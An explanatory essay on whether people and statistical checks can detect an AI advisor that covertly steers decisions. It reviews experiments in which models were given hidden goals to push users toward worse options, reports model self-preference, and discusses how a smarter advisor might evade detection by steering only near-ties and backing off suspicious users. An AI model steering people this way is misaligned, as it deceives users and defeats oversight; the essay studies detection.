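# Whether humans could detect covert steering by a much smarter advisor

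## What covert steering is and what would count as detecting it

An AI advisor recommends, informs or forecasts while a human makes the final choice. Covert steering happens when the advisor chooses its advice to move the person's decision toward an outcome the advisor prefers, without the person knowing. Philosophers and computer scientists mostly treat this as a kind of manipulation, a term they have trouble defining even for two people of similar ability. The case here is harder because the advisor knows far more than the person it advises.

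An engineer with eight job offers asks an advisor which one to accept. Five are clearly worse for her. The other three are near-tied, meaning so close in value to her that recommending any of them looks reasonable. If she could put numbers on everything she cares about, firm A would score 81, firm B 80 and firm C 79. The advisor would like people with her skills to end up at firm C, for a reason it never mentions. It writes that C has the shortest commute of the three, that the team she would join has lost nobody in four years, and that the pension vests early. All of this is true, but the advisor could have written an equally true letter about A's salary, or about how close B's work is to what she trained for. She goes to C, likes it well enough and has no complaints.

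She lost two points out of 81, which is less than she could ever notice, and the advisor got what it wanted. Now take a thousand engineers whose best three offers sit this close together. The small differences fall one way for some of them and another way for others, so an honest advisor would send roughly 333 to firm C. A steering advisor could send all thousand there, or 400 if it were careful, and anyone who read a single letter would find a sensible recommendation with sensible reasons. (How many letters a checker needs before 400 looks different from 333 is a question for statistics.)

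Steering can do more harm when the offers only look close in value to the engineer. An advisor that reads company accounts better than she does may expect firm C to close her team within two years, so that C is really worth 50 to her. It can still write a letter favoring C without a false sentence in it. The wider the gap in knowledge, the more decisions look like near-ties to the person when they aren't, and the harm in each of them can be large.

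### Error, open persuasion, lying and sycophancy

An advisor that recommends C because it misread the pension rules has made an error. Its advice moved her toward C, but it did not choose the advice for that purpose. Errors can also favor the same kind of option for years. A system trained on text flattering to large firms will keep recommending them without preferring any outcome, and its record may look just like that of a system that steers.

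The advisor would be persuading her openly if it told her that it wanted her at C and then gave its reasons. Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2019), in *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation*, point out that in both persuasion and coercion, the target usually knows that somebody is trying to influence her. She can then discount the advice or ask someone else.

Lying is the easiest form of steering to check, because someone can compare the statement with the facts. But an advisor can also steer by choosing which true things to say. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a person who does not want you to board a plane and tells you about recent crashes, all of which happened. *Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations* (2026) records a similar tactic, in which a shopping assistant gives only perfunctory treatment to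 the products it is not promoting. *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) names two skills that deception requires and persuasion does not: working out what the target cannot verify independently, and keeping a false story consistent. An advisor that says only true things does not need the second skill. Researchers at Google DeepMind have already run an experiment close to the job case. In *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026), Akbulut, Elasmar and colleagues gave a model a covert goal and, in one condition, told it not to invent misinformation or deceive the participant.

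Covert steering is harder to distinguish from deception in general than from lying. If the advisor intends its true letter to convince the engineer that C is plainly the best of the eight, and the letter does so, then the advisor has used true statements to create a false belief. Most definitions of deception would cover that.

Sycophancy means telling people what they already think or would like to hear. Goldhaber, in *Wise AI Advisors at the Hinge of History*, worries that AI advisors might entrench a person's existing beliefs with arguments that are convincing but not wise. A sycophantic advisor recommends A to the engineer who already leans toward A, and C to the one who leans toward C. A steering advisor pushes both engineers toward the same outcome, whichever option they already favor.

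### Which parts of manipulation are in dispute

Carroll and colleagues sort existing notions of manipulation along four axes: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. There is little agreement on which of these a definition of manipulation needs.

A system has an incentive to influence people if doing so raises the reward it receives in training. In a causal diagram of the training setup, this means a path runs from the system's actions to its reward through the person's beliefs or behaviour. Such paths are easy to create by accident. Yudkowsky's *User manipulation* claims that if anything an advanced AI wants involves steps that run through its users, then by default it has a reason to optimise the users too. Carroll and colleagues note that an incentive is neither sufficient nor strictly necessary for manipulation. A system may never learn to act on the incentive, and an untrained system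 could behave manipulatively to any degree by chance, though this is very unlikely.

Intent is the difficult part of the definition. Carroll and colleagues attribute intent to a system when it can be understood as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour affects some objective, but they concede that there is no agreed way to measure this. Without an intent requirement, the definition would include accidents, such as a harmful message that a system tried once while exploring at random. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018, revised March 2026) describes weaker requirements. Marcia Baron requires only that the manipulator aim to get someone to do what the manipulator wants and be reckless about the means. Michael Klenk requires even less, only that the manipulator disregard whether the method shows the target any real reasons. These weaker versions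 matter for software that tries thousands of page designs and keeps whichever ones hold people's attention. Covert steering, as defined above, is stricter because it requires that the advisor choose the advice for its effect.

Susser and colleagues define manipulation as intentionally and covertly influencing someone's decision by exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. Influence is covert, in their sense, if the person is not aware of it and could not easily become aware of it. The usual objection is that nagging and guilt trips are manipulative even though anybody can see them coming. Some philosophers therefore require instead that the intention behind the influence be hidden, though a teenager nagging for a phone doesn't hide that either. The hidden-intention version fits the job case, because the engineer knows that the letter will influence her, which is why she asked for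 it, but doesn't know how the advisor chose among the letters it could have written. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (2026) gives a similar definition of AI manipulation, in which the system covertly steers beliefs, emotions or decisions toward an objective hidden from the user. Covertness is hard to measure because people can be wrong about what a system did to them and, as Carroll and colleagues warn, merely asking whether it changed their behaviour may prompt them to say yes.

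Akbulut and colleagues distinguish two kinds of harm. Process harm is damage to a person's own reasoning, which they say manipulation always causes. Outcome harm depends on whether the person changed her belief or behaviour and was worse off for it. The European Union's AI Act focuses mainly on outcomes. Akbulut and colleagues read its Article 5 as banning subliminal and exploitative techniques only where they cause, or are likely to cause, significant harm. Two points out of 81 would fall far below that threshold, however many engineers the advisor sent to firm C.

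The most practical of these disputes is over steering someone for their own good. The Stanford entry describes a woman who has decided to leave an abusive partner but is tempted to go back, and a friend who manipulates her into keeping to her decision. Most people would not condemn the friend on balance, yet many would still prefer that he had found another way. Massimo Renzo, whom the entry quotes, replies that such a friend still imposes an end on her, even though that end is for her to reach her own goal. The legal scholar Cass Sunstein also allows for ethical objections to well-motivated manipulation, certainly where people have not consented to it. The definition here counts such manipulation as steering for a reason that has little to do with ethics. An advisor that steers people toward what it considers good for them will often leave them satisfied, and a checker who looks only for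 damage will then miss the steering.

Something like well-meant steering already shows up in today's assistants. *HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) used test messages in which a simulated user holds a very odd value, such as a fondness for palindromes, and faces a choice between that value and something conventional like money. It scored whether the assistant went along with the value or pushed the user toward the money. Across 25 models, Anthropic's supported human agency most overall but did worst on this test. The assistants did this pushing in plain text, in reply to a single message, where another model could score it. The result is therefore evidence that assistants have a view about what is good for people, but it is little evidence about whether a much smarter advisor with such a view would act on it covertly.

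### The honest benchmark

Advice is steered if it differs from the honest benchmark, which is what the same advisor would have said if it had aimed only at informing or serving the person it advises. Let *h* be how often an honest version of the advisor would recommend each offer in a given kind of case, and *d* how often the actual advisor does. Steering makes *d* differ from *h*. Checkers can estimate *d* by sampling as much of the actual advisor's advice as they like, but they aren't given *h*.

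The engineer cannot write the letter that an honest advisor of equal ability would have written, because she lacks that ability. A careers counsellor or an older, trusted model can write a letter for comparison, but it will be a weaker advisor's letter. When the strong advisor disagrees with it, either the strong advisor used better judgement or it was steering, and better judgement is the reason for having a strong advisor. Goldhaber expects AI advisors to give good answers, but lists as a reason for scepticism that it may be too hard to validate that the advice is wise and accurate.

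There may also be more than one *h*. Carroll and colleagues faced this problem with recommender systems, the software that decides which posts or videos a person sees. To say that a recommender shifted someone's preferences, one has to say how they would have changed without it. The alternative could be random posts, posts in order of time, a competitor's recommender, or no platform at all, and each gives a different answer about how much the recommender shifted them. The same problem arises with advisors. An honest advisor that aims to inform might lay out A, B and C side by side and stop, while an equally honest one that aims to serve might recommend one to spare the engineer a hard choice. A checker who takes the first as the standard will wrongly accuse the second of steering.

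Forethought's *Desired behaviour for AI advising humans on important decisions* is an attempt to write down how an honest advisor should behave. Its draft text describes the AI as an advisor, not a decision-maker, that asks clarifying questions, raises options the user had not considered, and gently flags biases. A checker can look for all of these behaviours in a transcript. But an advisor with a hidden goal can also ask good questions, raise a fourth option and flag a real bias before recommending firm C, and the draft does not specify which firm an honest advisor would have recommended.

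### Whether any advice is neutral

Some would say that the benchmark doesn't exist for a capable enough advisor, rather than merely being hard to obtain. Suppose the advisor can predict which job the engineer will take after reading any letter it might write. It has three drafts, all true and equally informative. She will take job A if she reads the first, B if she reads the second, and C if she reads the third. Sending nothing doesn't avoid the choice, because the advisor also knows that she would drift into B without advice. Whatever it does, it knowingly determines where she works. Picking a draft at random is the closest it can come to neutrality, since the result no longer depends on which job it prefers, but the advisor still decides which drafts to pick from.

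Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who introduced the idea of the nudge, argued that people who design choices for others cannot avoid influencing them and might as well do it for good. For example, a surgeon has to mention either the 90% survival rate or the 10% death rate first, and some evidence suggests that patients choose differently depending on which they hear. The surgeon may have a vague idea of the effect of his phrasing, but a much smarter advisor would know how it would affect a particular patient on a particular day.

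Training can give an advisor a reason to steer its user. Yudkowsky's *User maximization* (2016) gives the example of an AI whose task is to maximise the probability that it carries out the user's instructions. If its objective also rewards it for changing the instructions, it has a reason to get the user to give easier ones. The same problem arises when an advisor is told to serve the engineer's goals and its letters help to form those goals. *Intent-aligned AI systems deplete human agency* makes this criticism of common approaches to AI safety, which model human judgement as if nothing influences it.

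But foreseeing an effect is different from choosing something for that effect, even when the effect is unavoidable. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of a man riding to a job interview in a subway car so crowded that he is bound to bump into people. A rival for the job is standing by the door, and the man uses the crush to bump his rival onto the platform as the door closes. He could not avoid bumping into people, but that does not excuse bumping his rival off the train. Prediction by itself does not reduce the engineer's agency either. The forum essay *Human Agency in a Superintelligent World* argues that people do not automatically lose their agency over an action because something else knows in advance what they will do.

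*The Reasons that Agents Act* (Ward, MacDermott and colleagues, 2024) turns the distinction into a test. Roughly, an agent intended to cause an outcome with its action if some other action would become just as good for the agent once it was guaranteed to cause the same outcome. In the paper's example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance and destroys Alice's car in the process. Bob would no longer want the fire if the insurance money were coming anyway, so he intended to get the money. He would still want the fire if the car were going to burn anyway, so he did not intend to destroy the car.

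In the letters example, the guarantee is that the engineer will take firm C whichever letter she reads. If the advisor sent the C letter to get her to choose C, it now finds the A letter just as good, so the test counts the outcome as intended. If it sent the C letter because that was the most informative of the three, it still prefers that letter. The test also gives the right result in the near-tied case, because an honest advisor choosing between equally informative letters was indifferent before the guarantee and remains so.

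This answers the argument in principle and gives the honest benchmark a meaning, but applying it to a real advisor is harder. Ward and colleagues show that we can infer an agent's intent from its behaviour alone if it finds the best action in every altered situation and changes its behaviour only when it gains by doing so. The advisor also has to believe the guarantee. If it suspects a test, it has a reason to keep behaving as before, and its behaviour then reveals nothing about its intent.

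A different kind of objection comes from law. Ashton's *Definitions of intent suitable for algorithms* (2021) notes that lawyers also count the side-effects of an intended act as intended if they were extremely likely. They call this oblique intent. By that standard, Bob intended to destroy the car, and an advisor that predicts people almost perfectly intends nearly every effect of everything it writes, whether or not it is honest. Oblique intent may be a fair rule for deciding who pays for the car, but it can't distinguish an advisor that is steering from one that isn't. Detection therefore has to use the narrower sense of intent, which is the advisor's reason for choosing the letter.

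### What a pass is worth

No one can observe that reason directly, so a checker has to infer it from four kinds of evidence. The first is the advice itself, whether one letter or ten thousand. The second is later outcomes, such as whether the engineer was glad of the job and whether the team kept its people. The third is behaviour under test, where the checker invents an engineer, adds or removes firm C, and sees what changes. The fourth is the advisor's internals, the numerical activity inside the model while it writes the letter. The internals are the most direct evidence of the reason, but only for someone who knows how to interpret them.

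Whatever the material, the same rule says what a result is worth. Let a pass mean that the check raised no alarm. Then

posterior odds of steering = prior odds × P(pass | steering) / P(pass | honest)

Odds are the probability that the advisor steers divided by the probability that it is honest, so a prior of 10% means odds of 1 to 9, or 0.111. Suppose honest advisors pass a check 95% of the time, the other 5% being false alarms. If steering advisors pass 20% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds by 0.20/0.95, or 0.21, which lowers them to 0.023 and the probability of steering to about 2.3%. A failure multiplies the odds by 0.80/0.05, or 16, which raises the probability to 64%. If steering advisors also pass 95% of the time, the probability stays at 10% whether the advisor passes or fails. The two checks might still produce identical reports, with the same tests and the same clean result.

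The prior probability that an advisor is covertly steering has to come from outside the check, mostly from what is known about how the developers trained the advisor and what incentives they gave it. People can reasonably disagree about this prior by a factor of ten and still agree on how much evidence the check adds, as long as they agree on how often honest advisors and steering advisors each pass it. The pass rate for honest advisors is easier to estimate.

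The pass rate for steering advisors is an average over very different systems. If half of them are clumsy and pass 20% of the time, and the other half are capable and pass 95% of the time, the average is 57.5%. A pass then lowers the probability that an advisor is steering from 10% to about 6.3%. But 83% of the steering advisors that pass are the capable kind, because the check mostly removes the clumsy ones, which are less worrying.

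Researchers can measure this rate only on advisors they know to be steering, which in practice usually means current models they have trained to have a hidden goal. An advisor much smarter than its auditors would presumably pass a check at least as often as those models do. If a check catches 80% of the models, the 20% it misses is better read as a lower limit on how often it would miss such an advisor than as an estimate.

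## Whether people notice steering by themselves

The easiest check on an advisor is the person it advises, because she already reads the advice, knows her own circumstances better than any auditor, and can ignore the advice if she grows suspicious. Several groups of researchers have given an AI advisor an undisclosed preference, let people talk to it, and recorded what they chose. Most people moved toward what the advisor preferred, and few remarked on it. Researchers often didn't ask people whether they had noticed the steering, so it is harder to establish how many failed to notice and how many noticed but said nothing.

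### Advisors that push a worse option

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation*, Sabour, Liu and colleagues (2025) randomly assigned 233 people to one of three advisors. The first was neutral and tried to serve the user, the second had a hidden objective, and the third had the same kind of objective plus a set of influence tactics from the psychological literature. Each participant worked through three scenarios, either purchases (a fitness tracker, a weight-loss medication, an online clothing platform) or personal troubles (low self-esteem, a fight with a close friend, criticism at work). Each scenario had one best option and three that were worse in recognisable ways. In the purchase scenarios, for example, one product did not exist, one was more than the user needed, and one locked the user into a subscription.

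The hidden objective was a score in the advisor's instructions. According to Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), the advisor would earn 100 points if the user ended up with the hidden option, 50 for either of the other inferior options and none for the best one. The advisor also had a profile of the user's personality, and each conversation lasted at least ten turns.

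Participants rated the options before and after the conversation. In the version that the journal PNAS published in September 2026, the steering advisors raised the odds of preferring an inferior option by roughly five to eight times, with shifts of up to 38 percentage points for purchases and 20 for personal troubles. The Standard's *HKU-Tsinghua study finds AI assistants can easily manipulate users* turned this into people choosing badly "five to eight times more often", which overstates it. The results section of the preprint shows why. With the neutral advisor, people switched to a worse product in 28.3% of cases, and with the plain steering advisor in 61.4%. The share a little more than doubles, while the odds go up about fourfold. (The preprint's abstract gives 35.8% for the neutral advisor, so small differences between these figures shouldn't carry any weight.)

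After talking to the neutral advisor, people switched to the best product in 31.7% of cases, compared with about 5% for either steering advisor. So the steered participants were pushed toward worse choices and also missed the help an honest advisor would have given them. A user who compares her decision with the one she would have made alone will not see that she missed this help.

The tactics made no reliable difference. An advisor with only the score in its instructions moved people about as far as one with a manual of tactics. Checking facts would have caught little of what the tactical advisor did. Sabour and colleagues counted fabricated information in 3.9% of its replies about purchases and 1.9% of those about personal troubles. It relied far more on making people feel good, which it did in nearly half of its replies about personal troubles.

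In feedback afterwards, 13.2% of people who had bought something with the plain steering advisor mentioned signs of an ulterior motive, as did 28.9% of those with the tactical one. For personal troubles, the figures were 8.1% and 9.7%. With the neutral advisor, nobody mentioned such signs for purchases, but 2.5% did for personal troubles.

Sabour and colleagues did not ask participants whether the advisor had a motive of its own, so these figures count only people who thought of it and wrote it down. Others may have been suspicious without saying so, which means the figures are not detection rates. The groups were also small, at about 39 people each, so 13.2% is around five people and 28.9% around eleven. It is plausible that tactics made the advisor's motive easier to notice without making the advisor more effective, but a difference of about six people is weak evidence for that.

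The rule for what a pass is worth still gives a rough idea of how much a user's silence is worth as evidence. For the personal troubles, if the probability that the advisor steers starts at 10%, a user who volunteers no suspicion lowers it to about 9.5%, because 91.9% of people with the plain steering advisor were silent and so were 97.5% of those with the neutral one. A user who volunteers a suspicion raises it to about 26%. That would be useful evidence, but it rests on about three people with the steering advisor and one with the neutral advisor.

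### Whether satisfied users tell a checker anything

Companies that deploy AI systems collect a lot of data on whether users liked the answer and very little on whether they suspected anything. In the published version of the experiment, 97.5% of participants with the neutral advisor called it helpful for purchases, compared with 86.8% of those with the plain steering advisor and 78.9% of those with the tactical one. For personal troubles, the figures were 87.2%, 86.5% and 75.6%, respectively.

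For personal troubles, the plain steering advisor and the honest one received nearly the same rating. Learning that a user found the advice helpful lowers the 10% probability to 9.9% for personal troubles and to 9.0% for purchases. Nonalgorithmic concludes that when hospitals survey their clinicians about a deployed model, a high score does not establish that the advice benefits anyone.

Complaints look more informative. With the tactical advisor, 21.1% of participants did not call the purchase advice helpful, compared with 2.5% for the neutral advisor. If those rates held generally, one user's dissatisfaction would raise the probability of steering from 10% to nearly 50%. But the 2.5% represents one person, and the same calculation for advice on personal troubles gives only about 18%.

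Complaints are also unreliable because honest advisors attract them too. Scientific American's *AI chatbots are suck-ups, and that may be affecting your relationships* describes a study in which chatbots were on average 49% more likely than a human to affirm what the user already thought. People who took interpersonal advice from such a chatbot liked it, and became less likely to apologise and more convinced that they were right. Users may rate an honest advisor that says they owe a friend an apology lower than a steering advisor that agrees with them about the friend and then recommends a product. A checker who ranked advisors by user ratings would then choose the steering advisor.

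### A worse choice that anyone could have calculated

Sabour and colleagues decided themselves which option was best, and a participant could reasonably disagree about, say, how to handle criticism at work. Greubel, Guhling and Herweg (2026), in *AI Persuasion and Financial-Decision Making*, gave people a choice with a right answer and paid them according to what they chose. Each investor first set an amount between 15 and 100 units to invest in each of six periods, then picked one of two funds that tracked the same fictitious index. Fund A took 2 units from every purchase and 9% of the final value. Fund B took 6 units from every purchase and 3% of the final value.

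For someone who puts in 100 units each time, the comparison is

A: (100 − 2) × 0.91 = 89.2

B: (100 − 6) × 0.97 = 91.2

and the market then multiplies both numbers by the same factor. B is therefore better whether the index rises or falls. For someone who puts in 40 units, A comes out at 34.6 and B at 33.0, so A is better. The two funds tie at about 67 units. At 100 units the wrong choice costs about 2% of the money, which is close to what the engineer lost when she took 79 points in place of 81. The difference is that the investor could have found it with a calculator.

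In an experiment by Greubel and colleagues, 63.7% of investors who received no advice chose the better of two funds. Others consulted a chatbot, running on OpenAI's GPT-5 mini, that the researchers had instructed to promote a randomly chosen fund. When it promoted the better fund, 87.2% chose correctly. When it promoted the worse one, only 34.4% did, so the chatbot misled about half of the people who would otherwise have chosen correctly. Each group had about 300 investors, which makes the result much firmer than any based on 39 people.

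When the researchers asked the same model neutrally which fund was better, it answered correctly 99% of the time, so the effect did not come from the model confusing the two funds. The researchers also gave it no persuasive strategies. Fees, which an honest advisor would have discussed too, came up in nine conversations in ten, and appeals to authority were rare.

Even investors who could choose the right fund on their own were often misled by the chatbot. Among those who invested 67 units or more, 87.7% chose correctly without advice, perhaps because many just picked the fund with the lower management fee, which happened to be the right choice for them. When the chatbot recommended the other fund, 48.4% chose correctly. Most investors did little to challenge the chatbot, since the most common number of messages they sent was one.

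Human advisors with a commission at stake could also steer investors toward the worse fund, though lay advisors did it less well. When a lay advisor promoted the worse fund, 48.8% of investors still chose the better one, compared with 38.4% when the advisor was a self-described financial professional. The group of professionals was small, and Greubel and colleagues found no significant difference between them and the chatbot, a small, fast model, when each promoted the worse fund.

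### Experts and near-tied options

All of these advisors pushed a worse option, so there was a mistake to find. The engineer's case had none, because any of the three jobs was a sensible choice. In *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin ran an experiment much closer to her case, with expert participants.

Fifty practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that studies cause and effect, worked with an AI coding agent to analyse data on a fictional advisory programme for farmers and recommend whether to expand or end it. The analysis involved four decisions, such as how to measure productivity and which farms to count, each with two defensible answers. A coin flip determined which answer the agent would favour, and the agent then made the best honest case for it. Mediafax's *Agenții AI pot influența judecata experților* adds that the agents had instructions not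 to misrepresent the data and to give way if the evidence went against them. Participants did not know that the agent had been assigned an answer to favour.

Participants chose the option the agent leaned toward 86% of the time, compared with the 50% expected if the lean had no effect. Among those who had stated a preference before the agent made its case, 60% switched when the agent disagreed with them and 6% switched when it agreed.

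The agent's lean on the final recommendation had a weaker and less certain effect. When it leaned toward expanding the programme to all farms, 54% of the analysts recommended that, against 36% when it leaned the other way. But in an exploratory analysis, the leans on the analytical decisions alone predicted 82% of the recommendations, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common answer. The recommendations depended on numbers that came from choices the agent had already influenced, so someone who watched only for pressure at the final recommendation would have missed the earlier influence.

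When they justified their choices afterwards, 77% of the participants repeated the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, and 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. Just over half thought that the recommendation was more their own than the agent's. This is weaker evidence that they missed the steering than it looks, because an analyst asked why she measured productivity per hectare will naturally give the reason, not say where she heard it. If the reason is good, she may reasonably have adopted it as her own. UA.News' *Analysts chose the AI’s position in 86% of cases* also notes that the experiment covered a single task and that the researchers had deliberately set the agent's leanings.

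Still, the participants did not notice that each decision had an equally good case for the other answer, or that a coin flip had decided which case they heard. A very attentive analyst might have asked the agent to argue the opposite side, but she could not have discovered the coin flip, because her conversation would have been the same if the agent had honestly preferred the answer it argued for.

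People may become worse at reporting what influenced them as they gain experience. The Transmitter describes an experiment in which researchers gave estate agents property listings with manipulated prices. The agents averaged seven to nine years in the job, and the listed price swayed them as much as it swayed undergraduates. The students admitted this, but the agents largely denied it and credited the neighbourhood, the features of the house and their own judgement. When a checker asks experienced users whether an advisor has influenced them, their answers will probably be confident but can't be assumed to be right.

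### What disclosure and warnings do

Greubel and colleagues found that disclosing a possible motive for steering had no measurable effect on investors' choices. To test whether people fail to notice steering because they don't know there is anything to notice, they told another group of investors that the chatbot came from their bank, and that a participant playing the bank would earn a bonus depending on the investor's choice. They expected this to make people sceptical. When the chatbot promoted the worse fund, 35.2% of this group chose correctly, compared with 34.4% of those not told about a bank.

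The investors knew that one choice paid a bonus, but not which one. A random draw decided that, so the recommendation was no evidence of which fund was better, and the sensible response was to ignore it and do the calculation. One possible objection is that the design changed both the bonus and the source of the chatbot at once. People may trust a chatbot from their bank more than an anonymous one, and that extra trust could have cancelled out any suspicion the bonus caused.

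*Commercial Persuasion in AI-Mediated Conversations*, the sponsored-product experiment cited earlier as an example of one-sided description, does not have this problem. About 2,000 people chose e-books, and according to Greubel and colleagues, explicitly telling users which product was sponsored did not significantly reduce the chatbot's influence.

General warnings have also failed. Neuroscience News' *AI Autocomplete Covertly Shifts Human Opinions* describes experiments in which more than 2,500 people wrote about issues such as the death penalty and fracking, some with a writing assistant whose suggestions favored one side. The opinions of those who used the assistant moved toward that side without their being aware of it. Telling them about the bias, either beforehand or afterwards, did not prevent the shift. The research appeared in *Science Advances* (Dolan, 2026, *AI autocomplete suggestions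 covertly change how users think about important topics*).

In contrast to these results, *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* provides one clear success. In the study, 488 people asked a chatbot for advice on a topic they felt unsure about. The chatbot, which ran on Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, had instructions to steer them toward a harmful belief without revealing its agenda. One group also saw an interface called DISARM. After the third reply, it displayed a notice saying that the chatbot could be manipulative and naming the kind of pressure in the latest message. From then on, it tagged each reply that used a manipulative tactic. Users could open a tagged reply to see the phrase in question, the name of the tactic, how it might be working on them and which hidden incentive it might serve.

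On a scale from 0 to 100, people without the interface moved an average of 15.3 points toward the harmful belief, compared with 3.3 points, or 78% less, for people with it. Given the margin of error, there is no serious doubt that this large effect is real. The researchers had picked statements on which people's beliefs shifted most in earlier work, so 15.3 points is probably high for conversations of this kind.

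The labels came from the manipulating chatbot itself. Before each reply, the researchers had it write a plan committing to at most one tactic and one incentive, and the interface displayed the plan's contents. They call this an oracle design, and chose it to test the effect of disclosure separately from the accuracy of a detector. This is reasonable for an experiment, but a user facing an advisor with a real hidden goal has no access to the plan, and if anyone did, the problem of detection would already be solved.

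The researchers tried to produce the labels from the text alone. Two of them independently annotated 100 replies and agreed only moderately, with a kappa between 0.35 and 0.49 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect). A language model used as a classifier agreed with them at a kappa between 0.01 and 0.11, barely better than chance. The researchers dropped the idea and list a reliable classifier as an open problem. The 78% is therefore the effect of correct information about the tactic and the goal, and there is no evidence yet that similar information is available when the goal is unknown. Whether a separate AI system could detect steering is a different question from whether people can.

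It is also unclear how far the labelled group learned to tell good advice from bad, because both groups talked to the same manipulative chatbot and nobody used DISARM with an honest one. A notice that a chatbot could be manipulative might make people discount honest advice just as heavily. The interface would then protect them from steering by making them ignore their advisor, which they could do without an interface.

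The researchers sorted all 1,927 messages that users in the labelled group sent, including those sent before the notice appeared. The most common response, at 40.5%, was to carry on with the conversation without resisting. Users disputed the content of the advice in 28.4% of messages, about six times as often as they challenged the chatbot's motives (4.6%). They asked for sources or proof in 1.1%. Disputing the content is a poor way to catch an advisor that steers by carefully choosing which true statements to make.

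The group without labels fills part of the gap that Sabour and colleagues left, because these researchers asked participants how they saw the advice. On a scale from 1 to 7, participants in this group rated the advice 4.3 for bias toward a particular conclusion, slightly above the midpoint, and rated their trust in the chatbot's good intentions 5.0. They seem to have sensed some one-sidedness without concluding that anyone meant them harm. We cannot tell how much of the 4.3 the steering caused without a rating for an honest chatbot.

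### Longer sessions, higher stakes and a smarter advisor

These experiments were short, with the median investor finishing in 14 minutes and the median analyst who used the agent in 65. Someone who consults the same advisor for years will see how some of her decisions turn out, and may notice that it always seems to favor large firms. But she may also stop checking its advice. The experiments offer only slight evidence on this. Sabour and colleagues' participants became somewhat more likely to shift toward a worse option in later scenarios about personal troubles, but the trend could easily be chance.

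The stakes were also low. Sabour and colleagues used hypothetical decisions, and Greubel and colleagues' participants earned less than £5 on average, including a fixed fee of £2.50. Someone choosing a pension will presumably read more carefully and may ask somebody else. That should make it harder to steer them towards a clearly worse option. It helps little when the options are nearly equally good, since a careful friend would also find firm C a sensible choice.

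How many people notice steering depends heavily on how subtle the advisor is. Before the main DISARM experiment, twelve people tried an early version of the chatbot, which was often so overt that they recognised its intent unaided. One said they felt that "it was trying to push me, but I didn't know how." The researchers then made the steering harder to notice, which took only a few changes to a prompt. Low rates of noticing are therefore partly a result of the experiment's design, and a similar experiment with a clumsier advisor could find that people are quite good at noticing.

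In most of these experiments, the advisor also had to push its option on everyone, however bad the option was for that person. An advisor with its own goal could give excellent advice on most questions and steer only when the options are nearly tied or the user can't tell that one is much better. It could also avoid steering anyone who seems suspicious. The DISARM chatbot already had an instruction to back off when a user resisted.

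None of the advisors was much smarter than the people it advised. GPT-5 mini and Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite are both small models, and GPT-5 mini ran at low reasoning effort. Stronger systems are more persuasive. Hackenburg and colleagues (2026), in *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, found that AI beat champion debaters at persuasion and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money. Persuading people is a different skill from going unnoticed, and an advisor that won every argument might arouse suspicion. But an advisor that can predict which arguments will persuade someone can probably also predict which will make them suspicious, and it only needs to win the few arguments that matter to it.

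## Statistical tests for a tilt in the advice

Any one letter recommending firm C looks sensible, so a checker has to compare many letters and look for a tilt. Advice is tilted if the advisor recommends one kind of option more often than an honest advisor would.

### The paired test

The simplest way to look for a tilt is to give the advisor the same case twice and change only who benefits from the answer. Suppose a checker suspects that the advisor favours companies that buy software from its developer. She describes an engineer with two about equally good job offers, from companies A and B, and mentions in passing that A is a customer of the developer. She then writes a second version that is identical except that B is the customer. She gives each version to a separate copy of the advisor, with no memory of the other version, and records which offer it recommends. She repeats this with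 many different engineers and shuffles the order of the offers, since models are sometimes biased towards the first option listed.

An honest advisor that thinks A is better will recommend A both times, so it picks the customer in only one of the two versions. An honest advisor that can't decide is as likely to pick the customer as the other firm. Either way, it recommends the customer in half of its answers. The checker therefore knows the honest rate without having to judge jobs as well as the advisor does, a requirement that makes this rate hard to establish in other tests. She can run the same test with a political party, a country or the advisor's own developer as the beneficiary.

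In *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models*, Lehr, Cipperman and Banaji (2025) tested whether models favour themselves. They posed as executives seeking advice. One was hiring a marketing manager, and the candidate had praised one AI model and been dismissive of another. Another was looking at security software that ran on one model rather than its competitor, and a third was considering a medical chatbot for a hospital. The researchers sent each version of the prompt 240 times to OpenAI's GPT-4o or Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash, 11,520 queries in total, and the models answered on a seven-point scale.

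In 20 of 24 comparisons, the models gave significantly higher ratings to the option associated with themselves. The gap was often less than a quarter of a point, too small to notice in a single rating. But the ratings varied so little that the self-associated option would win head to head 65.6% of the time. Instructions to be neutral and unbiased lowered this only to 64.9%.

To check whether GPT-4o rated products built on GPT more highly because they are better, Lehr and colleagues sometimes told a model that it was one of its competitors. When GPT-4o answered as ChatGPT, it rated the safety of the medical chatbot at 4.77 if the chatbot ran on GPT and 4.61 if it ran on Gemini. When they told it that it was Gemini, it rated the GPT version at 4.57 and the Gemini version at 5.12. The products were the same in both conditions, so their quality can't explain the reversal.

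Lehr and colleagues also nearly missed the effect. In an earlier word-association task on the public website, GPT-4o preferred its own name to Gemini's in 98% of items. Through the programming interface that most researchers use, the figure was 53%, indistinguishable from no preference. The interface version had no information about which model it was, and adding one line identifying the model raised the figure to 94%. A checker who had used only the programming interface would have wrongly concluded that the model had no preference, and a larger sample would have made her more confident in that conclusion.

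### How many decisions a checker needs

If an honest advisor recommends the customer half the time, the number of such recommendations in *n* decisions averages *n*/2 and varies by chance, with a standard deviation of √*n*/2. As a share of all decisions, that is 0.5/√*n*. A checker who accepts a 5% risk of a false alarm raises the alarm when the share is more than 1.645 standard deviations above 50%. To catch a real tilt of size δ 80% of the time, she needs δ to be a further 0.84 standard deviations above that line. Solving for *n* gives

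n ≈ (1.645 + 0.84)² × 0.25 / δ² ≈ 6.18 × 0.25 / δ²

Detecting a tilt of five percentage points takes about 620 decisions, and detecting a tilt of one point takes about 15,500. The number needed is inversely proportional to the square of the tilt, so a tilt half as large takes four times as many decisions to detect. Comparing answers within pairs usually takes somewhat fewer decisions, because pairs in which the merits settle both answers add no noise.

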